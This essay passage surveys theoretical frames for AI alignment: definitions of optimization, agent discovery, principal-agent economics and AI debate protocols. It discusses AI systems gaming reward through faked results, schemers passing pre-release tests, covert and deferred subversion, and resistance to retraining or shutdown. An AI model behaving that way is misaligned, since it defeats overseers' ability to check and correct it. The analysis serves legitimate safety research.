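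Every tree eventually dies, so Flint suggested asking only whether a system approaches its target by some time *T*. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes a similar idea that engineers already use, the set of all starting states from which a system reaches its target within a given time. If the square root program has four steps to get within 0.01 of the answer, a first guess of 1 is inside this set, but 0.1 is outside because the program gets only as far as 0.38. The paper also discusses critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small pushes as it approaches a sudden change. This slowdown is a sign that the basin is shrinking, and researchers can look for it without mapping the basin.

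These papers help once someone has chosen the states and the target, but they don't settle what optimization is. *Defining optimization*, a web page by a group working on the question, says there is still no accepted formal definition. The group is willing to count every attractor as an optimizer, though it thinks the more interesting ones are agents, and it still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. That is one group's view, but the objections to Flint's definition give some idea of why the problem is hard.

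### Time and size

Some optimization methods produce no intermediate estimates. To minimize (*x* − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2*x* − 6, equal to zero and solve for *x* = 3. A commenter pointed out that this looks like optimization, but nothing moves gradually from a basin to a target. Flint found the case fascinating but asked why a definition shouldn't involve time. Another reader suggested using the initial state of the whole computer as the starting point. The commenter replied that the possible starting states might not include the target states, so the target might not be a smaller part of the basin. A third reader proposed keeping "maximizer" for anything that finds the best value and "optimizer" for things that improve step by step. This distinction clarifies the terms, but people who worry about powerful AI presumably worry about both kinds of system.

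Flint doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target has to be, and one reader asked whether a difference of a single state would be enough. Another noticed that anyone can enlarge a basin by adding irrelevant variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Ten such variables with two possible values each would make the basin 1,024 times larger and leave the target the same size.

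Physics creates a similar problem. When a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box, there are more ways to arrange the atoms into the grown mushroom and its waste heat than into the original spores and soil, because the entropy of a closed system doesn't fall. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, so that the system can release its disorder elsewhere. Yudkowsky answers that we care about some variables and not others. If you set a switch that saves the world and release a photon of waste heat, the disorder has moved to something that doesn't matter to you. But then we need to know what matters to someone before we can say that a system is optimizing.

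Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a utility function. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, always prefers more speed but has no final state to reach. Flint worried that we could then describe anything as an optimizer by inventing a utility function that its behaviour happens to increase. A commenter offered a rock in a box as a counterexample, since it stays wherever you put it. Flint agreed that only a constant function would fit the rock, and that this should count as no optimization. He became more open to the idea, but said it would need a measure of how tightly the function constrains the system.

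He also accepted that a black hole swallowing a galaxy would qualify as part of an optimizing system, and said his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency. The reviewer thought the definition left out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning, a theory of dangerous optimization also has to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

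### A mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) offers a rival criterion, defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends to with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

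0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. It starts going left. If they leave the cheese on the right but make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side, it also learns to go left. Its choice depends on what its actions lead to.

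The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer if, among other assumptions, the agents always choose the best available option and respond to any change the experimenters make, and the experimenters can change how every variable depends on the others.

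The criterion has some unexpected results. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy generally isn't an agent once training has stopped, while the training process is. That seems less clear for a language model, which may change its behaviour after reading that the rules have changed.

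Kenton and colleagues note that Flint doesn't say which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and they doubt that retargetability can identify it, since a change almost anywhere will affect the outcome. But their own answer depends on how detailed the description is. In one common training method, a critic predicts rewards and an actor follows the critic's advice. A detailed diagram contains two agents, while a coarser one contains a single agent that influences its surroundings to get reward. Both are correct. Treating the actor as a passive mechanism is a mistake, because the diagram then implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. For the company's engineers, leaving out the second program would matter more than whether they count one agent or two.

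### What happened to the boundary

The question has changed from "Which of these things is the agent?" to "What does this arrangement keep returning to, and what would stop it?" The company's engineers therefore no longer need to find a boundary between the two programs, or to assume that one part must be responsible for the orders. They can also borrow an experiment from Kenton and colleagues. In the test environment, they tell the first program that its notes no longer affect orders, or retrain it under that rule. If it stops leaving notes, it was probably leaving them to influence the orders.

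Flint's definition applies to a complete system, so someone still has to draw a boundary, now around what is tested instead of around the agent. In the story, the engineers will catch the fault only if they include the file and the second program in the test. If a third program starts reading the file a month later, the company may get more unwanted orders. One reader illustrated the problem with a satellite. If its thrusters are part of the system, it returns to its chosen orbit after a disturbance. If they are treated as an outside disturbance, the system is heading for a different target, which is burnt wreckage on the ground.

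Dynamical systems theory provides ways to calculate basins of attraction and the disturbances that systems can survive, and Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm and a proof. These results are limited because someone must first choose the variables. Yudkowsky's measure also requires default probabilities, so people who disagree about what counts as an agent can end up disagreeing about what would have happened without one.

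The frame also excludes intentions. A reader who restated several alignment arguments in Flint's terms could find no natural way to say that an AI is trying to do what its user wants, because the definition describes only what happens. He did find that some arguments became simpler. For example, an attempt to switch off an AI is one more disturbance, and a system that can recover from many kinds of disturbance may recover from that one too.

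For a trained system, the most important unknown is the target. We can find the bottom of a valley from its shape, and we can read a builder's plan. To find a new AI system's target, engineers would have to disturb the system and watch where it goes, and it may behave differently in surroundings they haven't tried. Predicting the target in advance would require knowing which habits or goals training has produced, which Flint's definition does not cover.

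## Borrowing from economics: the principal-agent problem

Flint's definition leaves out whether a system is trying to do what its user wants. Economists have a frame for this kind of relationship, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from hers and whose work she can't fully observe. The manager who paid for a Finnish manual she couldn't read was a principal in this sense. The frame looks like a good fit for statement (c), the problem of how to reward correct answers when the judge can't check them.

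When two problems look this similar, it is tempting to adopt the vocabulary and stop there. Borrowing a frame properly takes four steps:

1. Match each object in the source field to an object in your problem.
2. List the assumptions behind the results you want to use.
3. Mark the assumptions that fail in your problem.
4. Work out which results still hold without them.

The second step is easiest with a small worked model, because summaries of a field tend to leave its assumptions out.

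### A worker in a gold mine

The owner of a gold mine hires a worker to look for gold. The setting comes from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), but the effort and pay are different here. A find is worth 2,000 to the owner and a failure 500. The chance of a find is 2/3 if the worker digs hard and 1/3 if he doesn't. Digging hard costs him 40 in effort, and the owner can't see whether he does it. His pay can't be negative, his best alternative is worth 0, and both of them are risk-neutral.

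With no bonus, the worker has no reason to dig hard, so the owner expects 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes it as an agent working less hard on the principal's project than he would on a project of his own.

Suppose the owner pays a bonus *b* for a find. The worker expects 2*b*/3 − 40 if he digs hard and *b*/3 if he doesn't, so he digs hard only if the bonus is at least 120 (assuming he does so when the two are equal). At a bonus of 120, hard digging brings in 1,500 on average and the bonus costs 80, which leaves an average profit of 1,420.

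If the owner could see the worker digging, she would pay him 40 for it and keep 1,460. Because she can't, she keeps 40 less, and the worker gets 80 on average for effort that costs him 40. Economists call his extra 40 an agency rent.

The textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* explains that hidden effort alone doesn't produce the rent. In this example, the worker earns a rent because the owner also can't fine him. If she could fine him 40 for a failure and pay him 80 for a find, digging hard would earn him 2/3 × 80 − 1/3 × 40 = 40 on average. That would just cover his effort, and the owner would get the full 1,460.

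The other classic difficulty, adverse selection, concerns what the agent knows before the principal hires him. For example, digging hard might cost some applicants 10 and others 40, and the owner can't tell which is which. A used-car seller who knows the car's faults is in the same position as these applicants.

### Salting the samples

Dishonest miners sometimes plant gold in the samples they send for testing, which is called salting. Suppose salting costs the worker 5, and the owner pays the bonus before she finds out how much gold there is. He stops digging hard, salts every sample and earns 120 − 5 = 115, compared with 40 for honest work. The mine still brings in only 1,000 on average, and the owner pays the bonus every time, so her profit falls to 880, less than she would have made by offering no bonus.

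Changing the bonus *b* doesn't help, because salting earns *b* − 5 and digging hard earns 2*b*/3 − 40, which is always less. The owner could instead send a random share of the samples to a laboratory that always detects salting, and pay nothing for a salted sample. If she tests 62.5 percent of them, salting earns 0.375 × 120 − 5 = 40, the same as digging hard. If each test costs 100, her profit is 1,420 − 62.50 = 1,357.50. She would gain from testing at any price below 672 a test.

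So an owner who knows about salting can work out what it costs her and how much to spend on preventing it. But an owner who has never heard of it will calculate a profit of 1,420 and offer the bonus, and she couldn't discover from that calculation that the worker has another option.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the highest profit she can guarantee whatever the others are. He proves that she can get it by paying a fixed share of output. In the mine, the best share is 20 percent of anything above 500, which is a bonus of 300 for a find. The worker can then earn 2/3 × 300 − 40 = 160 by digging hard. He will choose a method the owner doesn't know about only if it pays him at least 160, which requires finding gold at least 160/300 of the time, or about 53 percent. The owner's profit is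 therefore at least 500 + 0.533 × (2,000 − 500 − 300) = 1,140.

She gets this result without having to imagine any of the secret methods, but her profit when the worker simply digs hard falls from 1,420 to 1,300. The approach also works only if she pays for real gold. If the worker can salt the samples, the larger bonus makes things worse, as he earns 295 and her profit falls to 700.

### Matching the mine to a trained system

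The first three steps of the procedure give a table like this one:

| In the mine | In AI | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | Developers, users and people the system affects | Only when they want the same thing |
| Effort costs the worker something | Honest work uses capacity the system could spend on something else | Only if it has something else to pursue |
| A bonus the worker wants | Reward during training | Doubtful |
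| Pay can't be negative | Rewards can be negative | No |
| The owner knows what the worker can do | People know what the system can do | Less and less |
| The owner can measure the gold | The judge can check the answer | Not in statement (c) |
| A court enforces the contract | Developers can retrain the system or shut it down | As long as they keep control |

The second row is the least obvious, because a program doesn't get tired. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) handles this by modelling an AI agent that divides a fixed capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. Honest work then means giving up whatever the agent would have gained from the other task. This assumes that the agent values the other task, and whether a real system does is part of what statement (a) leaves open.

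LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, identifies a related difference. An employee arrives with his own interests, whereas an AI system's objectives are programmed by people, and the conflict arises because nobody can specify them completely. "Programmed" isn't quite right for a trained system, since nobody programmed the key collector to ignore chests. But a developer can still try to change what the system pursues, while the mine owner has to take her worker as he is.

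The third row matters most. A wage motivates a worker because he wants the money, while a training algorithm uses reward to change the system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds instead of assuming a perfect response. An early experiment suggests this is sensible. In an abstract posted under an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, Phelps and Ranson (2023) report that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are now very old, but the comparison shows that a more capable system needn't respond more to incentives.

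### Which results survive

The agency rent has no counterpart in training. It depended on a minimum for the worker's pay, but a developer can make rewards as negative as she likes. With the policy-gradient methods described earlier, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what the system learns on average, so only the differences between rewards matter.

The result about salting still holds, and it no longer requires the worker to want anything. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for an apparent find. Digging hard earns this reward two thirds of the time and salting earns it every time, so training will tend to strengthen salting whenever the system tries it.

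Inspection also carries over, but the required catch rate changes. If an inspector catches a share *q* of the salted samples and gives them no reward, salting earns 1 − *q* on average. Digging hard earns 2/3, so salting earns less once *q* exceeds 1/3. The mine owner had to catch 62.5 percent, and the threshold is lower here because effort no longer counts against the reward. Borrowing the 62.5 percent along with the idea would have meant paying for almost twice as much inspection as needed.

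Carroll's guarantee depends on the measured output being real, so it doesn't help with the staged video. The guarantee may help with tasks whose results people can eventually measure, like running a warehouse, provided the system responds to the rewards it receives.

### Hanson's challenge

The best-known attempt to apply this literature to AI was an argument that one prominent worry is exaggerated. Christiano had described a gradual failure in which AI systems keep getting better at achieving what people can easily measure, such as profits or few complaints, and these measures drift away from what people care about. Some systems also come to seek influence, and eventually people lose control.

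In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this is a claim about agency problems, which economists have studied at length. He thought it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agents' work, whereas Christiano seemed to be saying that they would grow until people were worse off than with no agents at all. Hanson knew of no support for this in the literature, which hadn't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run her kingdom would be better off with a less capable adviser.

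In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong responded with a list of young monarchs whose advisers had harmed them. Richard III was supposed to protect Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, and that Hanson's argument depends on something also being able to punish AI systems.

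A reader objected that stories about deposed children are a biased sample. To learn whether a wide gap in ability makes things worse, we would need to know whether advisers depose children more often than adults. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's point about punishment.

Armstrong also noticed a problem with Hanson's evidence. A model whose agents are all perfectly rational can't show what happens when agents get smarter. In the gold mine example, the worker already calculates perfectly, so the only way to represent a cleverer one is to give him more options. Adding salting to his options reduced the owner's profit from 1,420 to 880, less than she would have had without a bonus. Whether a cleverer worker is worse for her therefore depends on which extra options the modeler gives him.

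### What the literature can settle

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature to see who was right. Christiano told them that his story didn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems might earn ordinary rents and use them years later to outcompete or fight people. Economists study how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what he does with the money afterwards, and using it to harm his employer wouldn't count as an agency rent.

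Carlier and Davidson also considered the other familiar story, in which an AI does something its designers never imagined. They found that nearly all models rule out this risk by assumption, because they give the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions. They searched widely and consulted contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, along with a small literature on unawareness. In one model, a worker improves his short-run results at the expense of his employer's future profits, which she doesn't know he can do. Carlier and Davidson learned little from this because the result followed almost directly from the assumptions. They concluded that the uncertainty about such accidents lies in the assumptions about what the AI can do and what people have foreseen, and that economic models can't resolve it.

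Hanson objected in the comments that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his claim. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different from other agents should have to argue for that view. He added that real employers are unaware of a great deal, so if models without unawareness were failing to explain agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He also thought a model could be useful even if its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson answered that a sudden, very large gap in intelligence would make people unaware on a different scale. They agreed that departing this far from past experience counts against a story.

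Economists have since done some of the work that Hanson asked for. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) describes two models of delegation in which the agent is aware of more than the principal. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the agent tells the principal only about his most extreme options. In Lei and Zhao's model, the agent reveals only some of the circumstances the principal hasn't thought of. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the principal knows how the world works and the agent has the wrong model.

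*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal who doesn't know that some kinds of agent exist. An agent can tell her about them before she offers contracts. If she has overlooked only agents with higher costs than she expects, all of them tell her, because otherwise her offers won't cover their costs. If she has overlooked only agents with lower costs, none of them do, because a worker who can dig for 10 earns more if the principal believes that digging costs at least 40.

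This result isn't obvious from the assumptions, and it suggests a prediction to test in AI. If a system responds to incentives, it should more readily say that it lacks an ability needed for a job than mention an ability people haven't thought of. But the modeler still had to specify the kinds of agent that the principal overlooked. The result therefore supports Hanson's view that such models can be worth building, though Carlier and Davidson are still right that these models won't show whether an AI has found a way to stage a video.

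### Contracts with gaps

Economists have also studied incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts don't, because people can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, courts can't verify some facts, or the parties expect to renegotiate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) matches each of these causes to a reason why an AI system's reward is wrong. For example, a term that no court could enforce corresponds to a reward that nobody yet knows how to implement.

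Incomplete contracts work as well as they do because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across an empty room, and one day somebody leaves a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes will walk around it, because she knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it.

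Writing a rule about vases into the reward won't solve this. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured people, breaking the vase may be fine, unless it is sacred to the people waiting for help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and count that condemnation against an action.

That divides the difficulty into two parts, making the prediction and getting the system to count that prediction against an action. The first looks much easier than it did in 2019, because most language models could presumably tell you not to knock over the vase. The second is harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties such as damages and lost business are difficult to apply to an AI. They hope designers can build in something like guilt, but it would have to survive training that rewards the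 system when its misbehavior goes undetected.

They also borrow an older economic result about workers with several tasks. If the owner can measure one task but not another, strong incentives for the first will draw effort away from the second, so she may do better with weaker incentives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about a similar concern in AI. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but the robot's objective includes only some of them.

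Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. At first this helps, and if the system passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the total reaches 20, the highest possible. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement, and if nothing can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, less than it started with.

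Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected things can get bad enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for it, and they give exact conditions for this. They also show that people can end up better off if they keep updating the objective as conditions change, for example by switching to diversity and well-being once those have fallen too far. This advice is useful, but designers have to know the current conditions to follow it. They can't correct the objective in time if the system has learned to make a miserable community look happy.

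The economic comparison is less encouraging for systems that would resist such updates. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that when a contract turns out to be wrong, the worker usually has to be paid to accept a new one, so a highly strategic AI might need to be "bought out" of its old reward. This resembles the compensation Armstrong proposed for shutdown and would presumably have the same flaws, including that the robot could let its shutdown button come loose.

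### Old names for scheming

Rauba and colleagues go further, arguing that AI researchers' terms for two forms of scheming, covert and deferred subversion, are unnecessary because these are just moral hazard and adverse selection. In covert subversion, the system is already working against its principal and hiding it. In deferred subversion, it behaves well until it has gained enough trust or freedom to act.

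The older terms do come with advice. For hidden action, economists recommend monitoring and paying for results. For hidden types, they recommend screening, which means offering choices that lead different types to reveal themselves. Michael Spence's model of education is a famous example. Suppose a job pays 100 with a certificate and 40 without one, and earning the certificate costs an able applicant 30 and a less able one 80. The able applicant earns it because 70 after costs is more than 40. The less able applicant would be left with only 20, so he takes the job without it. The employer can now tell them apart, even if applicants learn nothing by earning the certificate.

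If the certificate cost both applicants 30, they would both earn it and the employer would learn nothing. The same problem can arise when developers test an AI before release. A capable schemer can probably behave well in a test as easily as an honest system can, so a pass tells developers very little about which one they have. They would need a test that is harder for the schemer or makes it give up more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that if a misaligned system loses more than an aligned one when people override its decisions, its willingness to ask for human input could be a signal. But a patient schemer might accept a few unwelcome decisions in order to be trusted.

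So the older vocabulary helps a researcher who knows the models behind it, because she can ask what would make the two types behave differently. But it also loses some information. "Adverse selection" covers both an honest-looking schemer and a car with a bad gearbox, although only the schemer waits for less scrutiny before acting. The newer term, "deferred subversion", connects the hidden type before release to the hidden action afterwards. The standard model also assumes that the agent's type is fixed before the contract, whereas developers may change a system's type by training it further.

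Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear for AI because nobody has properly defined what counts as a contract with a language model. They suggest that releasing a model to the public might serve as the contract. By that standard, a system that sabotages its developer's own research before release would belong under adverse selection, even though sabotage is a hidden action. The paper doesn't offer a new theorem or experiment. It ends with questions for future work, such as what contract would lead an AI to reveal its abilities.

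### Applying the five tests

Calling statement (c) a moral hazard problem restates what it already said: the judge can't see whether the system did the work or only made it look done. Calling deferred subversion adverse selection doesn't change much either until someone specifies a screening test. The new names are still useful for searching the economic literature.

The unknown that matters most in statement (c) is whether a high rating reflects a good outcome. In the gold mine, the equivalent questions are whether the worker can fake a find and how often an inspector would catch him. If people can answer both, they can use the frame to work out how much inspection to do, which makes the problem easier. Otherwise, the difficulty has moved to listing the worker's possible actions and knowing how reliably the inspector catches fakes.

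The story of the staged video ends as badly when we retell it. The AI has an easy way to get a high rating, like the worker with his salted samples, and the raters give it full marks. They could add inspections, but the inspectors would have the same trouble telling that the cameras show a fiction. More inspections don't change what training rewards if they never detect the fake.

The frame's greatest strength is that it has produced new results. Treating reward design as an incomplete contract led to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and to the finding that regular updates can help. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly conceptual. It goes further by formulating the principal's choice of reward as an optimization problem and providing a method for adjusting a language model's outputs as it runs.

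The principal-agent frame covers only systems that respond to incentives. It is of little help in understanding a key collector that hoards keys out of habit, or what a system does with influence it has already gained. It also usually assumes a single principal, but a chatbot that flatters its users may give them what they rewarded without serving the developer or the people those users later misinform.

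Someone working on statement (c) can therefore borrow the inspection calculation from economics without the agency rents. She still needs an inspector who is better than the raters at telling real gold from salt. A more expert person may be enough for a mine, but not once the AI understands the work better than any expert. She would then have to get the information from AI systems themselves, without being able to take their word for it.

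## Oversight as interactive proof

Complexity theorists study how much time, memory and communication it takes to solve a problem. They have long asked what a weak judge can verify by questioning a powerful prover she has no reason to trust, which is much like statement (c). They look for a line of questioning that will catch a lying prover, whereas an economist would look for the right payment.

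### Questioning a prover

Suppose you can't taste the difference between two brands of cola, but a friend says he can. You toss a coin to choose a brand, pour it where he can't see, and ask him to name it. If he is bluffing, he has an even chance of being right about each glass, so he has about one chance in a million of naming twenty glasses correctly. After twenty correct answers you can be confident that the colas differ, although they still taste the same to you.

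This is a small interactive proof, with you as the verifier and your friend as the prover. A proof system needs completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, which means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. Soundness covers even tricks that nobody has thought of, whereas the owner of the gold mine had to know about salting before she could work out how to prevent it.

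The theorem IP = PSPACE identifies which problems a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning one prover. Polynomial time means that her running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. She can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who wins many board games under perfect play, for which nobody knows a fast method.

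The proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't work when the answer depends on human judgement. It requires the verifier to turn the computation into a polynomial and evaluate it at points that match no real input. A person can say whether a photograph shows a diamond, but she has no answer for three times one photograph plus five times another. Theorists model her as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A result relativizes if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, and that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team considers relativization essential for any result about AI safety.

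### Adding an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, which gives the judge a second prover to argue the other side. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can then decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. This result does relativize, so the judge can consult a person.

We can see how this works in the earlier game of number scrabble, at the point where the first player holds 5, 8 and 4 and her opponent holds 1 and 2. Alice says the first player can now force a win, and Bob disagrees. A judge who can't analyse the game can tell them to play it out, with Alice as the first player. Bob takes 3, Alice takes 6, and the judge adds 5, 4 and 6 to get 15. If Alice's claim is true, she has a winning answer to every move Bob makes, and if it is false, Bob has a way to stop her. The judge has to look at only one line of play, even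 in a game with twenty turns and ten choices at each turn, which can go 10²⁰ ways.

Debaters can narrow an argument in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function, the second disputes a line that calls a library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the transcript she reads, and concludes that she has to read very few even for complex tasks.

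### A mistake nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people played the debaters. Some of the tricks they found were fixable. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and wait to see which meaning was easier to defend, but cross-examination helps prevent this. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a debater presents a long argument with a fatal mistake that is very hard to find.

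In the standard example, Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so she offers 91 subclaims, each stating that a different number in that range doesn't divide 8,633. Bob can run a quick test which shows that 8,633 isn't prime without revealing a factor, so he knows that at least one subclaim is false, but not which one. For a number this small, he could find the factor 89 by division, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits. If one of *N* subclaims is false and Bob checks one at random, he has a 1/*N* chance of finding the mistake.

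The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The 2018 theorem remains true because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. With that power, Bob would find the factor.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2024, takes those limits into account. Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person can judge. Bob points to a wrong step and the judge checks it. Under this frame, Bob no longer has to solve hard subproblems to find the mistake, but Alice may have far too much to write. If every claim splits into ten, six levels deep, she has to write a million steps. In the coding example, she would have to document why every piece of the program works before anyone had questioned it.

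### Betting on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, lets Alice split her claim into subclaims without writing everything out. Bob assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. She gains or loses the size of his error, depending on whether she is right about its direction.

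In the prime number example, Bob says that 8,633 is certainly not prime and that each subclaim has a 90/91 probability of being true. To keep the calculation short, suppose the judge settles the first subclaim Alice chooses. If Alice doesn't know the factor either, she can only pick a subclaim at random and say that 90/91 is too low. She gains 1/91 if the subclaim is true and loses 90/91 if it is false, so on average she gets

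90/91 × 1/91 − 1/91 × 90/91 = 0

An argument whose mistake neither side can find therefore earns her nothing.

Now suppose the number is 8,641, which is prime, and Bob is lying. He can give the same probabilities as before. All 91 subclaims are true this time, but whichever one Alice picks, she can show only that he is wrong by 1/91, so he faces almost no penalty for a big lie about the number. The protocol can't distinguish right arguments from wrong ones when they depend this delicately on their parts, so it rejects them all.

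### Stable and fragile arguments

Long chains of reasoning have the same weakness. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is right with probability 0.99, the probability that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Bob can make a sound conclusion look doubtful by raising just a 1 percent doubt about each step. If the conclusion needs only a majority of 100 independent supporting claims to be right, the same small doubts leave it practically certain.

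Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability without assuming that errors are independent. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose exactly one step in the chain is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. For the majority, the conclusion fails only if 50 supports fail at once. If one support fails on average, 50 can fail together at most 2 percent of the time, so ρ is 2.

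The earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now the paper's last three authors. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which take each subclaim on its own, and these can be very different. In the chain, for example, each step alone has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but if exactly one step is wrong and the first 99 are right, the last is certain to be wrong. Being able to find such an error is an advantage of the formalism, because an informal proposal would have had no theorem to check.

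The corrected theorem guarantees a minimum average payoff to an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a stable argument. If she is often wrong about the main question, some Bob with not much more computing power can keep her payoff below that minimum. Developers could therefore tell from her average payoff whether training had worked, as long as it had also found a good enough Bob. The theorem doesn't show how to find one, because its proof constructs him by a procedure that requires the true answers. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

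### Catching a lie without recognizing it

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and they continue with that one.

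For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 600 studies support a drug, and backs this with 400 subclaims, each that a particular study supports it. If her main claim is false, at least 100 of the subclaims must be false too, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about medicine and picks at random. If she had claimed only 301 supporting studies, one mistake could have overturned the majority, and Bob would have objected that the argument was too sensitive.

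The general calculation gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it plays the role of ρ. If 100 of 400 supporting studies must be wrong to change the conclusion, each study gets a weight of 1/100 and the total is 4. In a chain of 100 steps, any single error changes the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1 and the total is 100.

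If an argument has five levels and ρ is 4 at each, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 7,000 times would raise that probability to 99.9 percent. That is a lot of questions for a person, but checking everything would take about 9.5 billion questions if every claim splits into 99.

The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. Each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better on such arguments.

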